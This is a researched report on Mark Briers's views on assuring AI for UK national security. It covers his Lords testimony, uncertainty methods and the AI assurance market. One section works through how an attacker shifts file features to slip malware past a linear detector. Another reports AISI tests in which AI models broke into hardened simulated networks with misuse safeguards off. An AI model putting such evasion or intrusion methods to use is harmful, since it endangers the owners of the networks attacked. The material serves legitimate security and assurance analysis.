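# Mark Briers on assuring AI for national security

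## Who Mark Briers is and what he has said in public

Mark Briers is a British statistician who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and security. In 2017 he became director of the defence and security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He was later lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app, which alerted people in England and Wales if they had been in contact with someone who had the virus. He is now vice-president of research alliances for AI and robotics at the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), according to EIT's *Enterprise Operations*.

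Before armed forces or intelligence agencies use an AI system that a private company built, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough for the job. AI assurance is the work behind that decision. Briers has said little about it in public, although he spent several years in work that connected British security bodies with AI researchers. His longest testimony, to a House of Lords committee in November 2017, is mostly about cybersecurity. The rest of the public record consists of statistical papers, notices of talks and an interview from his later time in telecoms.

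### Assurance, robustness and uncertainty

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. In national security, systems from outside suppliers are often the hard ones to assure. The Turing Institute's case study *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* is about how security bodies can evaluate such systems before deploying them where the stakes are high. The institute proposes a framework for supplier and customer to exchange information about a system, so that both understand its risks.

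Two narrower terms come up often in this work. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an attacker. Uncertainty quantification means giving a measured level of confidence with a system's output, such as "probably, at about 70 per cent" instead of just "yes".

Suppose a ministry buys software that monitors its computer network and raises an alarm when an account behaves like an intruder's. To test robustness, the ministry might hire someone to steal files so slowly that the theft looks like ordinary work, or run the software through a week in which half the staff suddenly work from home. Uncertainty quantification concerns the probability the software gives that each alarm is real. If it gives some alarms a 90 per cent chance, about nine in ten of them should be real. An analyst with forty alarms and one afternoon to check them can then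 use the probabilities to decide which to check first.

A product can have one of these properties without the other. It might give accurate probabilities in a normal month but miss the patient thief, or catch the thief without giving any probabilities. Assurance draws on both sets of test results and much other evidence, such as what the supplier disclosed and who responds to alarms at night, to reach a judgment about using the product on this ministry's network. The same evidence would not be enough to decide whether to install the software on a warship.

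### Career

Briers completed his PhD at Cambridge in 2007. According to the University of Exeter's *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), the notice of a seminar he gave, his doctoral work developed sequential Monte Carlo techniques for "state-space filtering and smoothing". A state-space model has two layers: a hidden quantity that changes over time, such as the true position of a ship, and noisy measurements of it, such as radar returns. Sequential Monte Carlo tracks the hidden quantity with many weighted guesses. At each step the algorithm moves every guess forward according to a model of how ships move, then multiplies its weight by the probability of the new radar return if that guess were right. In the simplest version, guess $i$ at time $t$ has weight

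$$w_t^{i} \propto w_{t-1}^{i}\, p(y_t \mid x_t^{i}),$$

where $x_t^{i}$ is the guessed position and $y_t$ the measurement. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to one and, from time to time, discards the weak guesses and copies the strong ones. The result is a spread of possible positions with odds attached, for instance 70 per cent of the weight north of a headland and 30 per cent south of it.

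Filtering uses the measurements so far to estimate where the ship is now. Smoothing revises the estimate for an earlier moment using data that arrived afterwards. *Sequential Monte Carlo Smoothing with Parameter Estimation* (2016) includes the "generalized two-filter smoother" of Briers, Doucet and Maskell (2010) in its survey of smoothing methods. A two-filter smoother combines a forward pass through the data with a backward pass from the end.

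This background helps to explain his later views. A statistician with this training expects an answer to come with the probability that it is right, and Briers applied that standard to his own work. The first version of the COVID-19 app gave each user a risk score. Briers, Charalambides and Holmes (2020) objected in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* that the score was not based on a probability model.

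Before joining the Turing Institute, Briers worked in defence and security for more than 16 years, directing research in statistical data analysis and leading large teams, which puts his start in about 2001, well before he finished his doctorate. The short biographies from Exeter, Imperial College London and the CogX technology festival (*Mark Briers*) are nearly identical on this period, and none of them names an employer.

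The Turing Institute announced its defence and security partnership, led by Briers, on 28 June 2017. *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (Research Professional News, 2017) lists the partners as GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Ministry of Defence. The ministry took part through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and Joint Forces Command, which ran capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force. The partnership was to work on data-science methods and also research intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust.

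When Briers presented the programme at Exeter in July 2019, its research included cloud security, Arabic sentiment analysis (software that judges whether an Arabic text is favourable or hostile) and "scalable MCMC". Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a probability distribution too complicated to calculate directly, and the scalable versions aim to make it workable on very large datasets. Dstl also supported a Turing study of how machine learning could help to detect anthrax and nerve agents on surfaces, according to the government page *AI and data science*. All of this research is about using data science for security. The nearest item to assurance in the published descriptions is "data privacy and trust", which is too brief to show that there was a testing programme.

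In May 2019 Cranfield University and the Turing Institute jointly appointed Briers professor of cyber security (SecurityInformed, 2019). They wanted to align their research and teaching on AI for defence, and Cranfield's pro-vice-chancellor for the field, Mark Richardson, pointed to a shortage of people with data science and AI skills. Briers was to divide his time between Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham and the institute's London headquarters. In a two-sentence statement in SecurityInformed, he said he hoped the institutions' combined expertise would help against cyber threats and modern slavery and in "keeping our nation secure", but he did not mention how to test the AI involved.

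He still held the Turing post on 17 March 2021, when he gave a webinar as both programme director and lead scientist on the app. None of the published biographies gives the date he left. Tim Watson of Loughborough University also held the post at some stage. Carter's *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues*, which reports Watson's appointment to lead the institute's defence and national security "grand challenge", calls him the "previous programme director". Briers later led AI work at BT, the telecoms company, and held an executive technology post at Royal Mail before joining EIT, where he runs research partnerships with universities and industry.

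The longest interview with Briers dates from his time at BT and appears in TM Forum Inform's *BT weighs AI’s impact on sustainability goals*, a trade article with figures up to December 2024. BT uses other companies' large language models, including Anthropic's, Meta's and Cohere's, rather than training its own. It reaches them through an internal platform that it built with Amazon Web Services so that it could change models without rebuilding its applications. Briers said this let BT keep comparing the models on performance, accuracy, energy use, cost and "hallucination potential", their tendency to produce false statements. For finished products such as Microsoft's Copilot, BT was developing an evaluation framework and planned to check suppliers' scores against external benchmarks.

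That is assurance of third-party AI, though Briers doesn't call it that. His point that an evaluation goes out of date when the model changes also applies to security work. If BT picked the right model today, he said, "in a month's time it will be different". But he was talking about a company's energy bill and carbon emissions, and the interview does not cover defence or what happens when somebody is trying to make the model fail.

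### The House of Lords hearing

The most substantial source for his views on AI and security is a transcript in the *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, was conducting a broad inquiry into AI. It held its fifteenth formal evidence session on 28 November 2017, which the chairman said was to discuss "the potential misuse of AI and the implications for cybersecurity". The committee put questions 143 to 152 to Briers and Chris Hankin, a professor of computer science who co-directed the Institute for Security Science and Technology at Imperial College London.

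UK Parliament's *What are the dangers of artificial intelligence?* (2017), the advance notice of the session, included some questions close to assurance. Members were likely to ask which kinds of AI application are most vulnerable to cyberattack, and whether mandatory stress-testing or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find and fix its weaknesses) would be necessary. At the session, the Bishop of Oxford raised compulsory stress-testing, but nobody asked in that form which applications are most vulnerable. Much of the session was about state hackers, small businesses, data protection law and the new National Cyber Security Centre.

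The committee left military AI to a second panel an hour later, whose members included the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the army officer Kitty McKendrick and a representative of the defence company Thales. That panel was to cover autonomous weapons and how much direct control humans should keep over targeting. So although Briers ran a defence programme, the committee never asked him how the armed forces should test a weapon or a targeting aid, and his silence on the matter is not evidence of his views.

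The transcript is about as reliable as a record of spoken evidence can be, because the committee sent both witnesses a copy to correct. The answers vary in depth. The two men shared an hour and agreed on nearly everything. On quantum computing, Briers had "nothing to add" to Hankin's reply. When the chairman asked whether the Computer Misuse Act needed updating, Briers said the subject was outside his comfort zone before suggesting that the Act did need updating. He was more comfortable discussing attackers, adversarial testing and the duties of researchers.

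He was also speaking as the head of a research programme. Hankin worried that AI and cybersecurity specialists would end up working separately, and Briers replied that the Turing Institute was bringing the two groups together so that they could "communicate in a common language". When the chairman pressed him, he accepted "full responsibility" for driving that work forward. His most important recommendation was more money for cybersecurity research to counter the AI threat. That may well have been good advice, but one would also expect the director of such a programme to ask for it.

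### The public record

Most of Briers's talks survive only as announcements. He gave a seminar at Liverpool on the day the Turing Institute announced his appointment, and the University of Liverpool's *Data Science within Defence and Security Programme at the Alan Turing Institute* (2017) gives the abstract. Imperial used much the same abstract for another talk, which listed the defence and security sector's main statistical and computing methods and its open research problems as topics. In 2019 he gave two seminars in one afternoon at Exeter. According to the University of Exeter's *Statistical Challenges in Cyber Security* (2019), the second covered the growing volume of data that organisations collect about their own networks and ways of spotting threats in it.

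Briers's work on the app is better documented. Besides the 2020 technical note, there is a recorded webinar, *Optimizing and understanding the impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Briers, 2021), and its slides, *NHS COVID-19 app* (Briers, 2021). He was also one of the thirteen contributors to the *Nature* article *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021).

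| Date | Kind | Subject | What survives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Paper with Doucet and Maskell | Two-filter smoothing | Published paper | *Sequential Monte Carlo Smoothing with Parameter Estimation* |
| 28 June 2017 | Seminar | Data science in defence and security | Abstract | University of Liverpool |
| 28 November 2017 | Parliamentary evidence | Misuse of AI, cybersecurity | Full transcript | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
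| 9 May 2019 | Keynote in Canberra | "Artificial Intelligence and Conflict" | Title | SecurityInformed |
| May 2019 | Statement | The Cranfield chair | Two sentences | SecurityInformed |
| 16 July 2019 | Seminar | The Turing programme | Summary and biography | University of Exeter |
| 16 July 2019 | Seminar | Statistics for cyber security | Abstract | University of Exeter |
| 25 May 2020 | Technical note | The app's risk score | Full text | Briers and colleagues |
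| 17 March 2021 | Webinar | The app's design and impact | Recording and slides | Briers |
| 17 June 2021 | Journal article | The app's effect on the epidemic | Published paper | Wymant and colleagues |
| Undated, Turing years | Talk | Data science in defence and security | Abstract and biography | Imperial College London |
| Undated, Turing years | Festival appearance | Not stated | Speaker profile | CogX |
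| Undated, BT years | Interview | AI and energy use at BT | Article with quotations | TM Forum Inform |

No extended public statement by Briers on how to assure AI for defence has come to light, and neither has a recording or transcript of his CogX appearance. The Canberra keynote has the most promising title, but the announcement gives no further detail about its content, and a talk on AI and conflict could have been about many things, including disinformation or drones.

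The Turing Institute has since published a good deal on assurance, but Briers did not write the main document, *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024). It came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the institute, and the defence and security programme that Briers once directed supported the research. The institute has also moved further towards defence under pressure from the Labour government, as Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. More than eight years after Briers appeared before the Lords, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) examined what limits the supply of assurance services and demand for them in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*.

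## Attacks on AI systems and testing before deployment

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters a model's input, without changing the model, so that it gives the wrong answer. An obvious target in security work is a detector, which is software that classifies files or network traffic as harmless or malicious.

### How an adversarial attack works

Suppose a detector measures 1,000 features of a file, such as the length of each part and how often certain commands occur, scaled so that ordinary files differ by about 1 on each feature. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and flags the file if the total is above 0.

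A malicious file scores +3, so the detector flags it. The attacker then looks at the sign of each weight. Where the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature by 0.05, and where it is negative, raises it by 0.05. Each change takes only 0.005 off the score, but all 1,000 changes push the same way:

$$\Delta s = -0.05 \sum_{i=1}^{1000} |w_i| = -0.05 \times 1000 \times 0.1 = -5.$$

The score drops from +3 to −2 and the file passes.

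Random changes of the same size would barely move the score. If a coin toss decided whether each feature went up or down by 0.05, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.16. A detector can therefore cope very well with noise and still fail against somebody who picks the direction of every change. The effect of such an attack also depends on the number of features. With ten instead of 1,000, changing every feature by 0.05 in the worst direction would move the score by only 0.05.

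Real attacks are harder than this example. The altered file still has to work, so the attacker can't change some features. If only 400 of the 1,000 could be changed, each would have to move by 0.075 to bring the score down to 0. The attacker also needs to know the weights, or at least their signs, and may have to steal a copy of the model or infer the weights by submitting many files and watching the scores. Modern detectors are often neural networks, which have no single fixed weight for each feature. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead calculate how sensitive the output is to each feature of a given file, change the features slightly in the direction that lowers the score most, and repeat.

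### Question 147

At a November 2017 hearing of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the Bishop of Oxford asked Briers and Chris Hankin how much of an issue recent developments in adversarial AI were for the wider use of AI systems. He then asked, "Do you see compulsory stress-testing as part of the future?"

Hankin answered first. His team at Imperial had been training an attacker to evade classifiers that other team members were building. He said that somebody who got into "the right part of the system" could learn a lot about what the classifier was doing and add enough noise to an attack to get past it. He described the success rates as very high but gave no figures. He concluded that AI could not be the only defence and gave the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. An attacker might have fooled an AI detector monitoring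 the network, but anyone standing near the centrifuges would probably have heard that something was wrong.

Briers agreed, then turned to penetration testers, who do this kind of work on ordinary networks. He expected "a large marketplace in the short to near term in AI ethical hackers", and hoped Britain would lead it. When the bishop asked whether these would be people with doctorates or bright teenagers, Briers said people with doctorates for now, although open-source tools would make the work easier for others.

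Neither man said whether stress-testing should be compulsory, and the bishop did not ask again. Briers's phrase "AI ethical hackers" could mean people who attack AI systems or AI systems that attack networks. The bishop's question and the talk of doctorates suggest that Briers meant people, but both kinds now exist.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. In the report's summary, the committee asked the Cabinet Office to consider the risks and opportunities of AI in its cyber security strategy and to conduct further research on protecting datasets from "data sabotage". It also wanted funders to make researchers show that they had thought about how others might misuse their work. The summary does not recommend compulsory stress-testing, and the committee thought AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage".

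Data sabotage is a different attack from the one Hankin described. The saboteur tampers with the examples a model learns from, for instance by labelling malicious files as harmless, so that it learns the wrong weights. The hypothetical detector's weights were as its designers intended, so protecting the training data would not have stopped the file.

### What a penetration test can establish

A successful penetration test proves that a weakness exists, and the tester can show the owner how to reproduce it. It is much harder to draw a conclusion when the tester finds nothing.

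If a tester runs a detector on 300 malicious files, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it catches all of them, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about one in a hundred such files. With a true miss rate of 1 per cent or more, the chance of catching all 300 would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent.

That calculation only works for random draws, and an attacker chooses files deliberately. A tester could apply a million random shifts to the file in the earlier example and never get it past the detector, while the one chosen shift works every time. So a clean test shows only that the testers found no way past the detector with the skill, access and time they had. It gives no upper bound on how often the detector will fail against an attacker.

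For a simple detector, an engineer can do better than testing by calculating how large a shift an attack would need. The absolute values of the weights in the example add up to 100, so no shift smaller than 0.03 per feature can bring a score of +3 down to 0. This guarantee covers every attack below that size, including those nobody has thought of. Useful guarantees of this kind are far harder to get for large neural networks.

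Repairs are also harder. The owner of a computer network can often fix a vulnerability with a software update. In the example, though, the weakness is spread across all 1,000 weights, so the owner would have to retrain the detector or choose features that attackers cannot easily change, and then test it again.

This matters for the question Briers and Hankin left open. A law that simply required stress-testing would ensure only that someone had tried to break a system. To ensure more, it would have to specify how much access testers get, how long they have and what counts as a pass.

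### What Briers predicted about attackers

Earlier in the hearing, at question 144, Briers said he had seen "no evidence" of AI malware on corporate networks in his years as a cybersecurity specialist in industry. His main forecast was that this would change "over the next five to 10 years", or between late 2022 and late 2027. The chairman asked about WannaCry, the ransomware that had disrupted the NHS that May, but Briers did not consider it AI "in any meaningful manner".

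At question 145 Lord Giddens asked whether only state-sponsored hackers would have the means to use AI. Briers expected states to have the means first and a wider group of attackers to have them in ten years' time. He based this on one analogy, that the threats common in 2017 had arguably come from states a decade earlier. Viscount Ridley objected that he had heard "blood-curdling" predictions about viruses 10 or 15 years before and the worst had not happened. Briers partly credited government advice and political pressure on companies such as Apple to patch their systems, which implies that his own forecast also depended on what defenders did.

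Hankin was less alarmed, saying at question 148 that AI-based attacks would probably be no different from human ones for the moment, and that ordinary precautions such as updating software worked well when people took them. Briers worried that advances in technology could overtake Britain's progress. He said he believed so when asked whether "the bad guys" could leapfrog the country's defences.

He made the same argument for more research money at question 152. He expected companies' investment in AI to grow exponentially and wanted spending on cybersecurity research to rise in proportion. This rule is crude, because the cost of defending a network need not follow the cost of building AI. It is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that states would come first, because if commercial investment drives the threat, the most capable tools may well come from companies.

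### How the forecasts turned out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced the best public measurements of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and asks a model to break into them. These tests measure AI as the attacker, so they are relevant to Briers's forecasts but not to how easily someone can fool a detector.

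AISI has been testing AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

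The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT section.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run.

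| Model | Range | Result | Median time | Median cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt | – | – | Constantin |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 | Constantin |
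| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 | Constantin |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success under these conditions was above about 78 per cent. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

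*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in defences was off for technical reasons, the software updates dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in setting up a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment. The lack of users and old equipment probably made it harder to attack, since careless users and forgotten machines tend to help intruders. AISI thought a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

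Zero Energy shows how little a test can prove, even when every attack fails. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks failed, so an owner who had tested the network only with that model might have called it secure, but the next models got in every time.

Success on a range does not show that criminals are doing the same thing, and for much of 2026 there was little evidence of real attacks. In late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with victims in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), though the article gives no count of incidents. Still, attackers were using AI against real organisations nine years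 after the hearing, with a year left in the period Briers had given. They were mostly using AI agents to operate known kinds of hacking tool, which fits his broad forecast that cyber weapons would become "more artificially intelligent".

His forecast about who would have these weapons was less accurate, though he was right that they would reach a wider group within ten years. By November 2026 the FBI was warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of the new attack tools. States may have used AI secretly long before that, so public evidence cannot show who was first. But the tools in the NCSC's warning began as software for authorised security testing, rather than spreading from state arsenals as his analogy suggested. The agency said attackers combined this software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Briers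 came closer to this in his reply to the bishop, when he said that open-source releases would put the techniques in more hands.

The delay is also far shorter than a decade. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed ones. The open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stayed at four to seven months, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of 2026.

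The closed models were also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

Hankin's more modest prediction has held up best in real attacks. None of the weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers exploit in autumn 2026 was new, and it thought standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly said in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that AI let attackers find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale but had not created new ways to attack. Zero Energy makes this less reassuring,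 because its builders had followed many of the recommended practices. After the result, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The market for testing

Briers also predicted a large market for AI ethical hackers. The best evidence on this comes from *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, published by Karner, Knack and colleagues in January 2026. Between August and October 2025, they reviewed government guidance and public information on the assurance market, and held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers in defence and security. The study covers AI assurance as a whole, including consulting, training and legal checks, so it does not show how much anyone spends on attacking models to test them.

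A market for AI assurance does exist. Karner and colleagues cite an estimate that it contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024, and a projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. They also cite research that found Britain ahead of comparable countries, which partly supports Briers's hope that it would lead. But these figures cover the whole economy, and the same research found both supply and demand below their potential.

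AI assurance is uneven across defence and security. One organisation in the intelligence community does nearly all its assurance itself and buys outside tools only for certain specialist tests. Intelligence bodies adopted AI early, when there were few outside suppliers, and they had the skills to build their own teams. The police outsourced accuracy and bias testing for live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Interviewees said the armed forces had "pockets of excellence" in testing generally but that their AI assurance was immature, and several said outside help was critical for them.

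Secrecy limits the supply of AI assurance, because an assurance company often cannot see the training data or learn how the customer will use the system, and so struggles to design a relevant test. Official guidance sets goals such as "safe" or "responsible" AI without specifying what a given system must achieve. Contracts are short, and a small company may not survive a pilot project that brings no further work or a deal that leaves it without the rights to its own tool. Suppliers also tend to concentrate on the most advanced models, while defence and security bodies need to test many that are less advanced.

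Some buyers regard assurance as box-ticking or assume that anything they have bought has already been assured. Others lack the money, the technical staff or realistic places to run tests. Vetting narrows the choice of supplier, and some officials distrust any process that happens entirely "outside of Crown control". Procurement is also slow, and one interviewee said it would produce "one model a decade" if models were bought in the same way as tanks.

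There is also no established certification for assurance companies, which may be the most serious obstacle to the kind of testing Briers had in mind. Failure to break a system is good evidence of its security only if the testers are skilled, and a buyer without its own experts will struggle to judge that. The government is developing a professional certification scheme and has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

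Fifteen interviews are too few to measure a market, and some of the findings rest on one person's account. But the interviewees broadly agreed that, eight years after the hearing, organisations wanted independent testing and were finding it hard to buy. What Briers had expected in the "short to near term" was still at an early stage in much of the sector he worked in.

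## Measuring uncertainty, from identity checks to the NHS COVID-19 app

An example with four guesses shows how sequential Monte Carlo, the tracking method from Briers's doctorate, can help someone make a decision.

Suppose a coastguard wants to know whether a ship has crossed a line 4 km from the shore. The four guesses put it at 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, each with a weight of 25 per cent, and ships of this kind usually move out by about 1 km between radar returns. To predict the ship's next position, the algorithm moves each guess out by roughly 1 km, with some random variation, to 2.1, 2.8, 4.2 and 4.9 km. The next radar return reads 4 km, with a typical error of 1 km, so the algorithm reweights the guesses to 7, 21, 43 and 29 per cent. It then draws four new guesses from these in proportion to their weights, so the one at 2.1 km will probably disappear and the one at 4.2 km may well appear twice.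 A real tracker would use thousands of guesses.

Although 72 per cent of the weight is beyond the line, the weighted average of the four positions is 3.96 km, so a coastguard who saw only the average would think the ship had not reached it. The coastguard can also choose how sure to be before sending a boat. If missing a crossing is five times as bad as a wasted patrol, it makes sense to send one whenever the probability of a crossing is above one in six. If the wasted patrol is five times as bad instead, 72 per cent is not enough.

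The percentages depend on the assumption about how ships move. If this ship has turned back, every guess is moving the wrong way, and adding more guesses won't help much.

Smoothing can correct some of this afterwards. If the next two returns read 2 km and 1 km, the ship probably never crossed the line, and the smoother lowers the earlier 72 per cent. The two-filter smoother that Briers worked on with Doucet and Maskell does this by multiplying two quantities:

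$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:T}) \propto p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\; p(y_{t:T} \mid x_t).$$

The first is the forward filter's prediction of the position $x_t$ from earlier data. The second is the probability of the current and later data given that position, which a separate filter calculates backwards from the end. The backward part is awkward because its values may not add up to a finite total over all possible positions. According to *Efficient Particle Smoothing for Bayesian Inference in Dynamic Survival Models* (2018), Briers and his co-authors dealt with this by starting the backward filter from its own prior distribution.

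In its basic form, the method compares every forward guess with every backward guess, so 1,000 of each require a million comparisons. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) describes ways to make the computation grow only in proportion to the number of guesses. However, *Revisiting the Two-Filter Formula for Smoothing for State-Space Models* (2023) found that, with this kind of filter, other smoothing methods had so far given better results than the two-filter approach.

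### Combining weak signs of identity

At the 2017 hearing of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Lord Giddens asked what face recognition meant for data security. Briers replied that he had worked with several biometrics together in the defence industry, and he recommended "fusing together multiple weak indicators of a person's identity", such as fingerprints, face and gait (transcript, question 150).

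The arithmetic is much the same as for the radar returns. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when the person is the one in question than when it is somebody else. To combine independent signs, one multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn. Suppose a guard starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a visitor is a particular wanted man, and three independent signs each have a likelihood ratio of 5:

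$$\frac{1}{100} \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 1.25.$$

Odds of 1.25 to 1 are a probability of about 56 per cent. One sign alone would give about 5 per cent, while a fourth independent sign would raise the probability from 56 to 86 per cent. So Briers's advice is sound, and combining a few mediocre signs can raise the probability a great deal.

This result depends heavily on the signs being independent, a condition Briers did not mention to the committee. If the three signs are face matches from the same photograph, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at about 5 per cent. Real signs are often partly independent. If the second adds a ratio of 2 once the guard knows the first, and the third adds 1.5, the probability is about 13 per cent. Errors in matching fingerprints and faces are largely unrelated, but a face match and a gait match from the same blurred video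 may well both be wrong. Software that treated the signs as independent and multiplied all three original ratios would report 56 per cent in each case, and the guard would trust that result more than a single face match because it used three signs.

### Adding noise to protect data

Baroness Grender asked how to protect personal data from misuse. Briers suggested differential privacy, which he described as adding noise (random changes) to data so that it becomes "mathematically semi-guaranteed" to be more secure. Lord Swinfen asked whether someone else could remove the noise. Briers described a "cat-and-mouse game" in which someone who understood the statistics of the noise could sometimes remove it using other information.

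He was right about noise added without a formal guarantee. Suppose a phone company publishes a man's position every minute, shifting each one at random by about 100 metres. People don't jump back and forth across a street every minute, so anyone who knows the size of the shifts can smooth the positions, as a radar operator smooths returns, and recover much of the man's route.

Differential privacy is stricter. It requires that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results, the publishing procedure $M$ satisfies

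$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

$\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's record can affect the output. In the terms of the identity check, it limits the likelihood ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.69$, no result can change the odds that a particular officer is in the data by more than a factor of two, even for an attacker who already knows every other record.

Suppose a ministry wants to publish how many of its staff have large debts, and the count is 40 without this officer and 41 with him. It can meet the guarantee by adding noise from a suitable distribution with a standard deviation of about 2. The proof assumes that the attacker knows this distribution, so knowing its statistics doesn't help him get round the guarantee. Briers was therefore wrong about properly implemented differential privacy when he told Lord Swinfen that there were "always ways to counter"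 added noise.

The guarantee weakens each time the ministry answers another question. After ten answers, the limit on the likelihood ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If the ministry answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the average would typically be out by only 0.2, which is accurate enough to tell 41 from 40. An organisation therefore has to limit how much it releases in total. The guarantee also doesn't cover what other sources reveal. Briers warned the committee that AI would get better at linking datasets to identify people, and Hankin added that researchers could do this by accident.

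### From a Bluetooth signal to a distance

The NHS COVID-19 app protected privacy mainly by collecting very little data. Phones exchanged random identifiers over Bluetooth, and the app did not collect its users' identities or locations. It had to estimate how close two people had been from the strength of the signal between their phones.

In empty space, doubling the distance weakens a Bluetooth signal by about 6 decibels. Pockets, bodies, walls and the model of phone also affect the signal, so readings vary widely even between phones that stay a metre apart. Lovett, Briers and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring proximity from Bluetooth Low Energy RSSI with Unscented Kalman Smoothers*, treated estimating distance as a tracking problem, with distance as the hidden quantity and signal strength as the noisy measurement. Their smoother is related to sequential Monte Carlo, but it uses a few guesses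 placed by a fixed rule instead of thousands of random ones, and summarises the result as an average and a spread. It assumes that the distance between two phones drifts at random, uses later readings to correct earlier estimates, and fills in gaps where readings are missing.

The smoother also needs a model of the signal expected at each distance. Lovett and colleagues built one version from known causes of variation, using calibration figures for 27 phone models, their UK market shares and the hours a day people keep a phone in a pocket or bag. They fitted four other versions to recordings made at known distances.

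They then tested all five on 45 encounters recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 26 of these, people were told to stay within 6 feet of each other for 15 minutes, and in the other 19 to stay at least 10 feet apart. They scored each model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random close encounter as riskier than a random distant one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

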